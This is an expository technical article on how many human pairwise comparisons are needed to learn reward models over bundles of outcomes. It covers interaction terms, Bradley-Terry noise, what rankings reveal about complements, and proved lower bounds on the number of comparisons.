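# How many human comparisons it takes to learn a reward model over bundles of outcomes

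## Bundles, complements and what "enough data" means

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a number to each thing people might judge, with higher numbers for things they prefer. Its best-known use is in training language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, a program fits a reward model to their choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses that score well. The method suits any setting in which people can say which of two things they prefer but would struggle to give either one a score.

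People often judge combinations of outcomes, such as which players a coach fields, which features a phone has, or which licences a telephone company wins at auction. Any set of outcomes is a bundle. Each of n outcomes is either in a bundle or not, so there are 2^n possible bundles. With 20 outcomes there are 1,048,576, far more than anyone could answer questions about. *Bayesian Optimization-Based Combinatorial Assignment* (Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues, 2022), a paper on designing auctions for bundles, gives 100 questions per bidder as an example of a workable limit.

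Those 100 are value queries, in which the bidder states how much a bundle is worth. In a comparison, the bidder says only which of two bundles is better, which gives at most one bit of information. But Balcan, Vitercik and White (2016), in *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons*, start from the observation that consumers price bundles unreliably and find it much easier to say which bundle they prefer.

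Whether a few hundred comparisons are enough to learn the rewards of a million bundles depends on how the reward of a bundle relates to its parts. If the rewards of the parts simply add up, twenty numbers determine the reward of every bundle, but often they do not add up. Some outcomes are complements, which are worth more together than the sum of their separate contributions. Feige, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *A Unifying Hierarchy of Valuations with Complements and Substitutes*, give the examples of a left and a right shoe, and licences for the same radio band in neighbouring regions. Licences for two different bands in one region are substitutes, worth less together than that sum, because the holder needs only one band.

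### Interactions

Write r(S) for the reward of a bundle S. For two outcomes i and j that are not in S, their interaction in the presence of S is

r(S with i and j) − r(S with i) − r(S with j) + r(S).

This is what j adds to the bundle when i is present, minus what j adds when i is absent. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) use the same expression in *Faith-Shap*, a paper on explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. They take a positive value to mean that the two outcomes increase each other's contribution, and a negative value to mean that they reduce it.

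The phrase "in the presence of S" matters because, as *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out, two elements may be additive in isolation and still interact once a third is present. For example, if a safe needs two keys, the keys are worthless without the safe, singly or together, but with it they are valuable as a pair.

A separate figure for every pair in every context would be unwieldy, so it helps to break the reward into terms, one for each group of outcomes. Set the reward of the empty bundle to zero. Give each single outcome its own reward as its term. Give each pair whatever remains of its reward after subtracting the terms of its two members, give each triple whatever remains after its three single terms and three pair terms, and carry on up to the group of all n. Calling the term of a group T m(T), the result is

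r(S) = the sum of m(T) over every non-empty group T inside S,

and, going the other way,

m(T) = the sum of (−1)^(|T| − |U|) r(U) over every group U inside T,

where |T| is the number of outcomes in T. Mathematicians call m the Möbius transform of r. The term m(T) is the part of T's reward that no smaller part of T accounts for, and the number of outcomes in T is its order. In this sum a single outcome's own value counts as a term of order 1; elsewhere "interaction" means order 2 or more. The interaction of i and j in the presence of S is then the sum of the terms of all groups that contain i and j and otherwise draw only on S. For the two keys, the pair term is zero and the whole effect sits in the term of order 3.

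Feige and colleagues note that every reward over bundles has exactly one such decomposition, so writing a reward this way assumes nothing about it. A learner makes an assumption only when it sets some of the terms to zero.

### An example with three outcomes

Suppose A and B are worth 1 each alone and 10 together, and C adds 3 to any bundle.

| Bundle | Reward | Sum of single-outcome values |
| --- | --- | --- |
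| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| A, B | 10 | 2 |
| A, C | 4 | 4 |
| B, C | 4 | 4 |
| A, B, C | 13 | 5 |

The interaction of A and B is 10 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 8. With C present it is still 13 − 4 − 4 + 3 = 8, so there is no third-order term. Four numbers (1, 1, 3 and 8) give the values of all eight bundles.

Now suppose someone can choose two of the three outcomes. A learner who knows only the single-outcome values ranks C first and ties A and B for second, so it picks C with either A or B, for a reward of 4. The best choice, A with B, is worth 10. More questions about single outcomes would not help, because the learner already has those values right.

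Asking about pairs would not help either if the reward were still assumed to be additive, meaning a sum of one number per outcome with no interactions. A truthful person prefers C to B, and prefers A with B to A with C. Under an additive reward, the first answer requires C's number to be larger than B's and the second requires it to be smaller, so no additive reward can reproduce both answers.

### Counting the free numbers

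The decomposition also shows how many parameters there are to learn. A reward with terms up to order k has one free parameter for each group of at most k outcomes: n for single outcomes, n(n − 1)/2 for pairs, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 for triples, and so on.

| Highest order allowed | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (additive) | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 (pairs) | 55 | 210 | 1,275 |
| 3 (triples) | 175 | 1,350 | 20,875 |
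| n (everything) | 1,023 | 1,048,575 | about 10^15 |

For 20 outcomes the step from additive to pairs multiplies the count by about ten, and triples multiply it by six or seven again. Both remain conceivable. The full model does not, and researchers who elicit preferences in practice rarely try it: *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) gives 2 and 3 as the usual limits on order. (Its own counts are lower by one, since it also fixes the reward of the bundle that contains everything.)

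We can reduce the number of parameters in a model by capping the order of interactions, or by allowing interactions of any order but only a few of them. Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions*, give a ranking of all the bundles of four elements in which three of the elements greatly lower a bundle's value when they occur together. A model with every term up to order 3 needs 14 numbers to express this ranking. Five are enough if the learner knows which terms to include: single values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a term of −10 for the triple. But the learner also needs data to find out which terms matter.

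Economists have mostly restricted rewards in a different manner, by limiting how far outcomes may reinforce each other, whatever the size of the group. Four classes recur in this literature:

- Additive: the reward of a bundle is the sum of one number for each outcome in it.
- Submodular: an outcome adds less, or at any rate no more, the more is already in the bundle.
- XOS: the reward is the maximum of several additive rewards, none of which uses negative numbers.
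- Subadditive: two bundles combined are never worth more than the sum of their separate rewards.

Balcan and colleagues illustrate XOS with a holidaymaker who values the same amenities differently at different resorts and chooses the resort with the highest total. *Learning Valuation Functions* (2011) places submodular rewards strictly inside the XOS class, and XOS rewards strictly inside the subadditive class. Additive rewards with no negative numbers belong to all three classes. This nesting assumes, as auction theory normally does, that adding an outcome never lowers the reward.

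The reward in the A, B, C example belongs to none of the four classes, since 10 exceeds 1 + 1. The wider classes do allow some positive interactions, though. Suppose three outcomes are worth 1 singly, 1 in pairs and 1.5 all together. This reward is XOS because it is the maximum of four additive rewards, three that give 1 to a single outcome and nothing to the others, and one that gives 0.5 to each. Any two of the outcomes are substitutes on their own (1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1), but when the third is present their interaction is positive (1.5 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0.5), which cannot happen under a submodular reward. Subadditive rewards exclude only bundles worth more than the sum of their parts, and XOS is somewhat stricter. If singles and pairs are worth 1, all three together can be worth at most 1.5 under an XOS reward, but as much as 2 under a subadditive one.

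### From answers to rewards

People do not answer comparisons with perfect consistency, and most methods assume a particular pattern of error. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring S to T a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(S preferred to T) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(S) − r(T))).

When two bundles have equal rewards, the model predicts that a person will choose each half the time. In the example, a person who follows the model prefers C to A (a difference of 2) 88% of the time and prefers A with B to A with C (a difference of 6) 99.8% of the time. Dividing every reward by ten lowers these chances to 55% and 65%, so under this model the scale of the rewards reflects how consistent the person is. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the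 empty bundle's reward can be set to zero without affecting the predictions.

Fitting the model means finding the reward that makes the observed answers most probable. Liu and colleagues show that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two alternatives' features. For bundles, each feature represents a group of outcomes and equals 1 if the bundle contains that group and 0 if not. When a person compares the bundle {A, B} with the bundle {A, C}, the value of A cancels. The difference in reward is B's value plus the A–B term, minus C's value and the A–C term, so a single answer depends on four numbers.

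People's choices may not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fit then converges on the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the real ones, giving the most weight to the pairs that occur most often in the data. The result may summarize someone's answers reasonably well but may still be a poor guide to pairs that the data seldom or never include.

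### What "enough" depends on

Sample complexity is the amount of data a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence, such as an error of at most 5% with at least 99% probability. For rewards over bundles, it depends on the goal, who picks the questions, how noisy the answers are, and the class of rewards the learner considers.

The least demanding goal is usually to predict comparisons. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) measures success as the share of test pairs that the learned and true rewards order the same way. For difficult classes, Balcan and colleagues relax this by counting a mistake only if the values of the two bundles differ by more than a certain factor, which they call the separation. With a separation of 2, misordering bundles worth 10 and 4 counts as a mistake, but misordering bundles worth 10 and 6 does not.

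Recovering the reward asks for the numbers themselves, and it can be much harder. Many rewards produce the same choices, and noiseless comparisons reveal at most the ranking of the bundles. Even where the choices do single out one reward, the data may approach it slowly. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering utility*, study choices between payments that depend on an uncertain state of the world. With N answers, their bound on the error in the recovered reward has the form

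(K √(V/N) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/N))^(1/D), times a constant,

where K is another constant, δ is the permitted chance of failure, V measures the richness of the class, and D is the number of dimensions of the alternatives or twice that number. Halving the expression in brackets takes four times the data. Halving the whole bound takes 4^D times, which for D = 5 is 1,024. The exponent is there because a sizeable error in the reward may change only a sliver of the choices, so the answers contain little trace of it. This is an upper bound for alternatives that vary continuously, and its numbers do not carry over to bundles of yes-or-no outcomes.

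Choosing a good bundle is a separate goal. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish elicitation methods that aim at a recommendation from those that aim to predict comparisons, and a recommendation may need far less than a full ranking. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), for example, covers the problem of finding the k best items, where the order of the rest doesn't matter. But a learner that predicts comparisons well can still choose badly. In the A, B, C example, the single-outcome values put 25 of the 28 possible pairs of bundles in the right order but still lead to the wrong choice.

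A passive learner uses comparisons that have already been collected, while an active learner chooses each question based on earlier answers. If those answers suggest that A and B are complements, an active learner can ask about them directly, whereas a passive learner can only find out if the data happen to include the right comparison.

The amount of noise in people's choices and its pattern both affect how much data is needed. Chambers and colleagues require only that people choose the option they prefer with a probability at least some fixed margin above one half. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that probability approaches one half as the two rewards get closer, so near-ties take many repetitions to settle. Pukdee and colleagues accordingly find that the amount of data needed depends on the typical gap in reward between the bundles compared and on how well the comparisons link all the bundles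 to one another.

The remaining factor is the hypothesis class, the set of reward functions the learner considers. A richer class is more likely to contain the truth, but also more likely to fit the noise. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) explains this danger for preferences in general. The usual measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the V in the bound above. It is the size of the largest set of questions for which the class can fit every possible pattern of answers. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, describe it as the largest sample size at which a theory is "never falsifiable". Until the data exceed that size, the class may be able to fit any answers to the learner's questions, in which case fitting them is no evidence that it will predict the next answer.

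Two questions from the example are whether B is better than C, and whether A with B is better than A with C. Additive rewards can fit only matching answers, B both times or C both times, while rewards with pair terms can fit all four patterns. More generally, suppose a class leaves all terms up to some order free, and the questions ask whether each group that has a term is better than the empty bundle, starting with the smallest groups. Each question involves a new free number, so the class can fit any sequence of answers. A standard result on linear classifiers shows that this is not possible for any longer list of questions, so the VC dimension equals the count of free numbers. For 20 outcomes, it is 20 with additive rewards, 210 with terms up to pairs, 1,350 with terms up to triples, and 1,048,575 with terms for every group. When questions arrive at random, the number of answers needed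 to predict well grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

Decision theory has a close parallel. *Learnability and Models of Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2018) compares expected utility, in which the weight of a set of states of the world is the sum of its members' weights, with Choquet expected utility, in which it can be more or less than that sum. Sample complexity grows linearly with the number of states for expected utility and exponentially for the Choquet model.

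## What comparisons can reveal about complements

If a person compares every bundle with every other and never makes a mistake, the answers give a ranking of all 2^n bundles. A learner can use that ranking to predict any further comparison and pick the best bundle from any list, but it cannot recover the reward and often cannot tell whether two outcomes are complements.

Take two outcomes, with rewards of 1 for the empty bundle, 2 for A, 3 for B and 6 for both. Their interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2, so they are complements. Now replace every reward with its logarithm, or with minus its reciprocal:

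| Bundle | Reward | Logarithm | Minus the reciprocal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A | 2 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| B | 3 | 1.10 | −0.33 |
| A, B | 6 | 1.79 | −0.17 |
| Interaction of A and B | 2 | 0 | −0.33 |

All three columns rank the bundles in the same order. A person with the rewards on the left would give the same answers as a person with the rewards on the right, although A and B are complements for one and substitutes for the other. Any transformation of the rewards that preserves their order would also leave the answers unchanged, so more questions of this kind would not help distinguish complements from substitutes.

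Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study what a learner could infer from unlimited data about rewards that build up over a sequence of actions. They point out that ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same decision. This holds when someone picks one bundle and is certain to get it. When actions have uncertain results, a ranking is not enough, because the learner has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one.

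### What a ranking can settle

Some rankings do fix the sign of an interaction. Suppose someone prefers tea with either milk or lemon to plain tea, but likes tea with both least, because the milk curdles. Milk improves plain tea but spoils tea with lemon, so the interaction of milk and lemon is negative for any numbers that fit this ranking.

Geneticists have counted how often a ranking determines the sign of an interaction, because the same arithmetic describes how mutations jointly affect an organism's fitness. There are 24 ways to rank the empty bundle, A, B and both without ties. In *Inferring genetic interactions from comparative fitness data*, Crona, Gavryushkin and colleagues (2017) find that eight of these rankings imply a positive interaction, eight imply a negative one, and eight are compatible with either. In *Sign Epistasis and the Geometry of Interactions*, Crona (2018) shows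 that the ranking determines the sign exactly when one of the outcomes helps in one context and harms in the other, as milk does. If people always welcome both outcomes, the ranking does not determine the sign.

Even then, comparisons can rule out an additive reward. If a person prefers A to B but prefers B with C to A with C, no additive reward fits both answers, as in the earlier three-outcome example. Crona gives an example with this pattern (A and B are swapped here) in which every added outcome raises the reward. The rewards are 1 for the empty bundle, 1.09 for C, 1.10 for B, 1.12 for A, 1.19 for A with C, 1.20 for A with B, 1.22 for B with C, and 1.30 for all three.

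The two answers also put the interactions in order. The B–C interaction minus the A–C interaction equals

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B with C) − r(A with C)],

and both brackets are positive. So the B–C interaction must be the larger of the two. But B and C need not be complements, because A and C could be substitutes instead.

Violations like this are common among possible rankings. Three outcomes make eight bundles, which people could rank in 40,320 ways. In 384 of those rankings, each outcome either always helps or always hurts. Crona finds that only 96 rankings fit an additive reward, all of them among the 384. Perfect answers will therefore often show that a reward model needs interaction terms without showing the signs of those terms.

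Economists call a reward supermodular if no interaction between two outcomes is negative, and many have used this as the definition of complements. Chambers and Echenique (2009), in *Supermodularity and preferences*, worked out which rankings a supermodular reward can produce. An earlier version, *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable* (2006), states that if adding an outcome always makes a bundle strictly better, some supermodular reward produces the person's ranking.

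Their proof covers more general alternatives, but a short argument is enough for bundles. We rank the bundles from worst to best and give them the rewards 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For any bundle S and two outcomes i and j outside it, S with both outcomes ranks above S with i and above S with j. Its reward is therefore at least twice either of theirs, and hence at least their sum. The interaction also includes r(S), which is positive, so the interaction is positive.

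Giving the bundles rewards of −1, −1/2, −1/4, −1/8 and so on has the opposite effect. S ranks below both S with i and S with j, so its reward is at least twice as far below zero as either of theirs, and the interaction is negative. The same ranking therefore fits both a reward in which all outcomes are complements and one in which all are substitutes. The interactions in Crona's example, measured with the third outcome absent, are as follows.

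| Pair | Crona's rewards | Rewards 1, 2, 4, … | Rewards −1, −1/2, −1/4, … |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | −0.02 | 21 | −0.66 |
| A and C | −0.02 | 7 | −0.44 |
| B and C | 0.03 | 59 | −0.27 |

B and C have the largest interaction in every column, as the ranking requires, but the signs of the interactions change from column to column. *Infinite supermodularity and preferences* extends the theorem to a much stronger property, which for bundles means that no interaction term of any order is negative. Every strictly increasing ranking is compatible with this property too.

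Allen, Hicks, Samuelson and Stigler suspected something similar between 1934 and 1950, and rejected supermodularity as a definition of complements. Chambers and Echenique say the earlier argument was incomplete because it showed only that the sign can be reversed at a single point. The suspicion is also correct for purchases, since if any reward explains what a consumer buys at various prices, a supermodular one does too.

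Ties are an exception. If either of two identical keys opens a door and the second adds nothing, a person prefers one key to none but is indifferent between one and two. Every reward function that fits these comparisons has a negative interaction between the keys. A learner can also test supermodularity jointly with other assumptions, such as diminishing returns to quantity, but those assumptions have no direct counterpart for outcomes that either hold or don't.

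### Sources of the missing information

Inconsistent answers can be more informative than perfect ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing a bundle depends on how much better it is, so the three versions of the first example predict different percentages:

| Choice | Reward | Logarithm | Minus the reciprocal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B over the empty bundle | 88% | 75% | 66% |
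| A with B over A | 98% | 75% | 58% |

The first row shows the gain from adding B without A, and the second shows the gain from adding B with A. If people choose to add B more reliably when they already have A, the outcomes are complements. The size of the interaction is the difference in log odds between the two choices. The log odds are 4 for the 98% choice and 2 for the 88% choice, so the interaction is 2.

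Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their setting, where noisy comparisons narrow down the possible reward functions more than noiseless ones do. They stress that this depends on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited repetition, which gives the learner the true choice probability for every pair.

What a learner infers about complements depends on the form of noise it assumes. A person might have rewards of 1 for neither outcome, 2 for A, 3 for B and 6 for both, and choose S over T with probability r(S)/(r(S) + r(T)). This person adds B 75% of the time, whether or not A is present (3 against 1, or 6 against 2). A learner that assumes the Bradley-Terry model on reward differences will recover the logarithms of these rewards and report no interaction. More comparisons would not expose the mistake, because both models predict the same percentage for every pair.

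A less serious error is to assume a logistic curve when the chance of a choice depends only on the difference in reward but follows some other curve. Comparing the two rows still gives the right sign for the interaction, though its size will be off. The sign can be wrong when the noise varies with the bundles. Suppose B is worth 2 with or without A, but respondents attend less closely to longer lists and are only half as sensitive to differences between them. They will choose B over the empty bundle 88% of the time, but A with B over A only 73% of the time. The learner will estimate an interaction of −1, although the true interaction is zero.

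Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that the percentage of people who prefer one response to another can also hide how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so both percentages are close to 100% even though the second choice matters far more. The datasets used to train language models also tend to contain a single answer for each pair of responses, which gives no percentage. A learner can make up for this only by assuming that different pairs share parameters, as the interaction models in this literature do.

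Questions about gambles can reveal the interaction without relying on noise in people's answers. One such question offers a choice between a coin toss that yields either both outcomes or neither and a toss that yields either A alone or B alone. Someone who maximizes average reward will prefer the both-or-neither toss exactly when r(A, B) + r(empty) exceeds r(A) + r(B), meaning the interaction is positive. If the rewards are 1 for neither outcome, 2 and 3 for the single outcomes, and 6 for both, the tosses average 3.5 and 2.5. If the rewards are the logarithms of those numbers, the averages are equal, and if they are minus the reciprocals, the A-or-B toss has the higher average. Skalse and colleagues cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that such choices determine total reward up to its scale and an added constant.

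This method's weakness is that people may dislike risk for its own sake. The A-or-B toss has less extreme results, so a cautious person might choose it even if the rewards were additive, which would make A and B look like substitutes.

A learner can instead measure the interaction in money. If someone would pay $2 to add B to the empty bundle and $4 to add it to A, the interaction is worth $2. This works only if a dollar is worth the same whichever bundle the person holds and however much they have already paid. A cruder option is to ask for graded answers, such as "slightly better" or "much better". To find the sign of an interaction, a learner only needs to know which of two improvements is larger, so even coarse grades can suffice if people use them consistently. Whitfill and Slocum object that points on a rating scale have no fixed size, so five points need not mean five times as much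 as one.

They favour money, and asked five annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. Annotators reported that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than choosing between the responses. A model trained on the amounts predicted those for held-out pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on the choices. This comparison favours the first model, because it was trained on the same kind of answer that the test used, but it suggests that the amounts contain more than noise.

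Whitfill and Slocum also found that the amounts cluster more tightly than they would under a logistic curve, which they count against the Bradley-Terry model. This evidence is weaker, because the model's logistic curve describes the noise in judging one pair and doesn't restrict how the strength of preference varies between pairs.

Their main theorem is that no algorithm can always find the language model a developer would like best if its data consist of comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. In their illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another does slightly better on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. The result depends on asking about one prompt at a time. A developer who could compare the two models as whole bundles of improvements would pick the better one.

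### Answers from many people

So far the answers have come from one person, but reward models usually pool answers from many, and differences between people can then look like interactions. Gentzkow (2007) met this problem in *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarity*, a study of the *Washington Post*, its free website and a rival paper, the *Washington Times*. The 2006 working paper, *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarities*, describes a survey of 16,179 adults in the Washington area between 2000 and 2003. People who read the *Post* online were more likely than others to read it in print, which suggests that the two editions are complements but may only reflect that some people like news and read it in every form.

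An example with only two products, A and B, shows why the survey data were not enough on their own. The data would consist of three independent numbers, the shares of people who choose only A, only B, or both. The model has five unknowns: the average appeal of each product, people's sensitivity to price, the interaction between the products, and the correlation between people's tastes for A and for B. A large share choosing both could come from a strong interaction or from a strong correlation.

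Gentzkow used two further kinds of evidence. Internet access at work and a fast connection at home make it easier to read news online, but should not make a printed paper more attractive. If the print and online editions were complements, people with this access would read more print. After controlling for traits such as age, education and income, Gentzkow found that they read less.

The survey also asked what people had read in the past 24 hours and in the past five weekdays. People who treat the editions as complements tend to read both on some days and neither on others, whereas news enthusiasts who treat them as substitutes are more likely to alternate between them.

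The website's estimated effect on the print edition's profits went from positive to negative as the model accounted for more of the differences between people. When the model ignored those differences, the website appeared to add $10.5 million a year. Accounting for measured traits cut the apparent gain to about $5 million. With unmeasured tastes also included, the two editions turned out to be substitutes, and the website reduced print readership by about 27,000 a day and print profits by $5.5 million a year.

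The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions more than is ideal. Prices hardly varied, the record of repeated choices was short, and the model gave everyone the same interaction. However, a simpler regression using the internet-access variables gave the same sign. Gentzkow also notes that such estimates depend on what else is available. If CNN viewers always read the printed *Post* and never the website, the two editions will look like substitutes to a researcher who has no data on CNN. That result is correct while CNN is on the air, but it is of little use for predicting how the editions would interact without it.

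The lesson applies to later work such as *Patterns of substitution among newspapers in Norway* (Pires et al., 2025). The paper estimates an interaction for each pair of newspapers or newspaper groups, but it models differences in taste using only observed characteristics, an approach that gave the wrong sign in Washington.

Gentzkow's newspaper readers chose freely among all the combinations. When a researcher sets the comparisons, pooling people's answers can distort the result in the other direction, making opposed tastes look like complements and shared tastes look like substitutes. Suppose half of a population values A at 4 and B at 0, and the other half values A at 0 and B at 4. Nobody's reward has an interaction. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 74% of answers favour A over the empty bundle (the average of 98% and 50%), and 74% favour B. An additive reward fitted to those answers predicts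 that 89% will favour both over the empty bundle. The true figure is 98%, because both together are worth 4 to everyone. A learner given these three percentages will infer an interaction of about 1.9. If half the population instead valued both outcomes at 4 and the other half valued both at 0, the learner would infer an interaction of about −1.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that comparisons of pairs alone cannot determine both the averages and the correlations of rewards in such a population. In their model, the rewards of the alternatives vary from person to person according to a joint normal distribution. For three or more alternatives, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations produce exactly the same preference percentages for every pair. For example, if all the averages are equal, every comparison splits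 50–50, however the rewards are correlated.

Asking people to choose the best of three alternatives reveals how their tastes for those alternatives are correlated. If tastes for A, B and C are unrelated but equally strong, each alternative wins a third of the time. But if people who like A nearly always like B just as much, A and B split their supporters and C wins about half the time. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices determine all the averages and correlations, apart from the overall scale and anything that shifts every reward equally.

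The theorem covers complements if we treat the empty bundle, A alone, B alone, and A and B together as four alternatives. The share of people who prefer one bundle to another depends on the average gap in reward divided by the spread of that gap across the population. Pairwise comparisons therefore cannot distinguish a small gap that people agree on from a large one that they disagree on. Best-of-three choices can distinguish the two, so they also determine the sign of the average interaction. This result assumes normally distributed rewards, and the proof excludes populations in which everyone's reward is exactly additive.

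In simulations with equal averages and strongly correlated tastes, a model had to predict a person's choice between two alternatives from their ranking of four others. It did no better than chance when trained on comparisons, but was right 79% of the time when trained on best-of-three choices. The differences were smaller in real data on films, jokes and sushi. Best-of-three training raised accuracy there by one to five percentage points, to within about two points of a standard model that ignores correlations. Most of what one can predict in those data comes from some items being more popular than others.

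Correlations mattered more for choosing a set of items. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues looked for the best menu of two kinds of sushi, where a menu is worth as much to each diner as the item that diner likes best on it. Two items that please the same diners are substitutes on this menu, even if both are popular. The model without correlations picked fatty tuna and ordinary tuna. The best-of-three model replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, and more people then found their favourite on the menu. Sea urchin divides opinion and tends to appeal to people who care less for tuna.

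The number of best-of-three answers needed grows with the square of the number of alternatives, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this growth. That square is 16 for the four possible bundles of two outcomes and about 10^12 for all possible bundles of 20. Their guarantee also contains the factor γ^−24, where γ is the smallest chance of any particular ranking of three alternatives. Three alternatives have six rankings, so γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10^18. The guarantee is therefore useful for its rate of growth, but not for estimating how many questions to ask.

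## Proved limits when nothing is assumed about the reward

Leaving ties aside, a learner that always finds the right complete ranking of 2^n bundles needs at least log2((2^n)!) error-free comparisons. Each comparison has two possible answers, so q comparisons can produce at most 2^q different sequences of answers. The learner needs a different sequence for each of the (2^n)! possible rankings, so (2^n)! can be at most 2^q.

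With three outcomes, it takes at least 16 comparisons to tell the 40,320 possible rankings of the bundles apart. The minimum rises to about 8,800 for ten outcomes and about 19.5 million for 20. Someone who answered one question every ten seconds, day and night, would need a little over six years to make 19.5 million comparisons.

Choosing the questions more cleverly would not reduce the number of comparisons much, because ordinary sorting already comes close to the minimum. Merge sort, which ranks two halves of a list separately and then combines them, needs at most 9,217 comparisons to rank every bundle of ten outcomes, or 19.9 million for 20 outcomes.

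Finding the best bundle takes fewer comparisons than ranking them all, but still a large number. To be sure of finding the best of 1,048,576 bundles, a learner must see each of the others lose at least once, which takes at least 1,048,575 comparisons. A learner that can accept a highly ranked bundle needs far fewer. If it draws 459 bundles at random and uses 458 comparisons to find the best of them, that bundle has a 99% chance of being in the top 1%. However, the top 1% contains more than 10,000 bundles, and the best of them may be worth far more than the rest.

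### If more is never worse

A natural first assumption is that adding an outcome never makes a bundle worse. This settles any comparison in which one bundle contains the other, but with 20 outcomes only 0.6% of pairs meet this condition. The assumption never settles a comparison between two different bundles of the same size.

Suppose someone always prefers a larger bundle to a smaller one and ranks bundles of equal size in any order. All such rankings satisfy the assumption. With 20 outcomes, there are 184,756 bundles of exactly ten, and ranking those alone takes about 3 million answers. Ranking the bundles within every size takes about 16 million in total, so the assumption saves at most 17% of the original 19.5 million.

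If adding an outcome never makes a bundle worse, no bundle is better than the one with all 20 outcomes. But if people can have only ten of the 20, finding the best ten can still take 184,755 comparisons.

### Additive rewards

Additive rewards allow far fewer rankings. Outcomes that two bundles share cancel, so a comparison depends only on whether the rewards for one group of outcomes add up to more than the rewards for another. Each outcome is in the first group, the second group or neither, so n outcomes give (3^n − 1)/2 different comparisons, leaving out the case where both groups are empty and counting swapped groups once.

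We can picture the n numbers as a point in n-dimensional space. Each question divides the space in two along a flat boundary, and all points in the same region between boundaries produce the same ranking. *Near-optimal linear decision trees for k-SUM and related problems* (Kane, Lovett and Moran, 2017) uses a variant of a standard result: m boundaries create at most (2em)^n patterns of answers, including ties, where e is about 2.718. Substituting the number of questions for m shows that the base-2 logarithm of the number of patterns is at most 1.585n² + 1.443n.

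| Base-2 logarithm of the number of rankings | n = 10 | n = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No assumption | about 8,800 | 19.5 million |
| More is never worse | at least 6,000 | at least 16 million |
| Additive | at most 173 | at most 663 |

An additive ranking of a million bundles therefore contains no more information than 663 yes-or-no answers. Comparisons can recover part of this information almost as efficiently as the count allows. Kane and colleagues prove that, when some outcomes may be unwelcome, a learner can find out whether each bundle is better or worse than the empty bundle using a constant times n² log n comparisons, and that no method can do this with fewer than a constant times n².

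Their method adds answers together to infer new ones. If someone prefers A with B to C, and prefers C with D to A with E, adding the two inequalities shows that they prefer B with D to E. Kane and colleagues prove that in any collection of roughly n log n bundles, the answers about some of them determine the answer about another. The learner draws a random batch of twice that size, compares each bundle with the empty one, sorts the batch, and infers what it can about all the bundles it has not asked about. On average, each round settles at least half of the undecided bundles, so about 20 rounds are enough for a million bundles.

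The same method could produce a full additive ranking, but it would need questions such as whether S beats T by more than U beats V. With ordinary comparisons alone, learning the full ranking can take many more questions. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko, 2011) studies pairs of neighboring bundles in an additive ranking that can be swapped to give another additive ranking. Swapping such a pair changes only that comparison and those formed by adding the same outcomes to both bundles. A learner has to ask one of these comparisons to know which bundle comes first, so the full ranking takes at least one comparison for each such pair.

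Chevyrev and colleagues construct rankings in which the number of these pairs is the (n + 1)th Fibonacci number. This number is 89 for 10 outcomes and 10,946 for 20, and it grows by about 62% with each further outcome. Recovering an exact ranking can therefore take exponentially many comparisons, even when the reward is additive.

Other additive rankings take far fewer comparisons to determine. If the outcomes are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, n comparisons can confirm that each is worth more than all the smaller ones combined, which determines the whole ranking. *Subset comparisons for additive linear orders* adds that when there are few outcomes, the quickest way to determine any additive ranking starts by ranking the individual outcomes.

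Finding the full ranking also takes fewer comparisons if the outcomes' values are whole numbers between −B and B. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a constant times nB log(nB) comparisons are then enough. The method relies on ties, because each tie gives an equation that the n values must satisfy. The rankings above that need many more comparisons don't contradict this result, because they use values as large as 2^(n−1). With human comparisons, the ties are likely to be the weak point, since a person would have to recognize exactly when two bundles are equally good.

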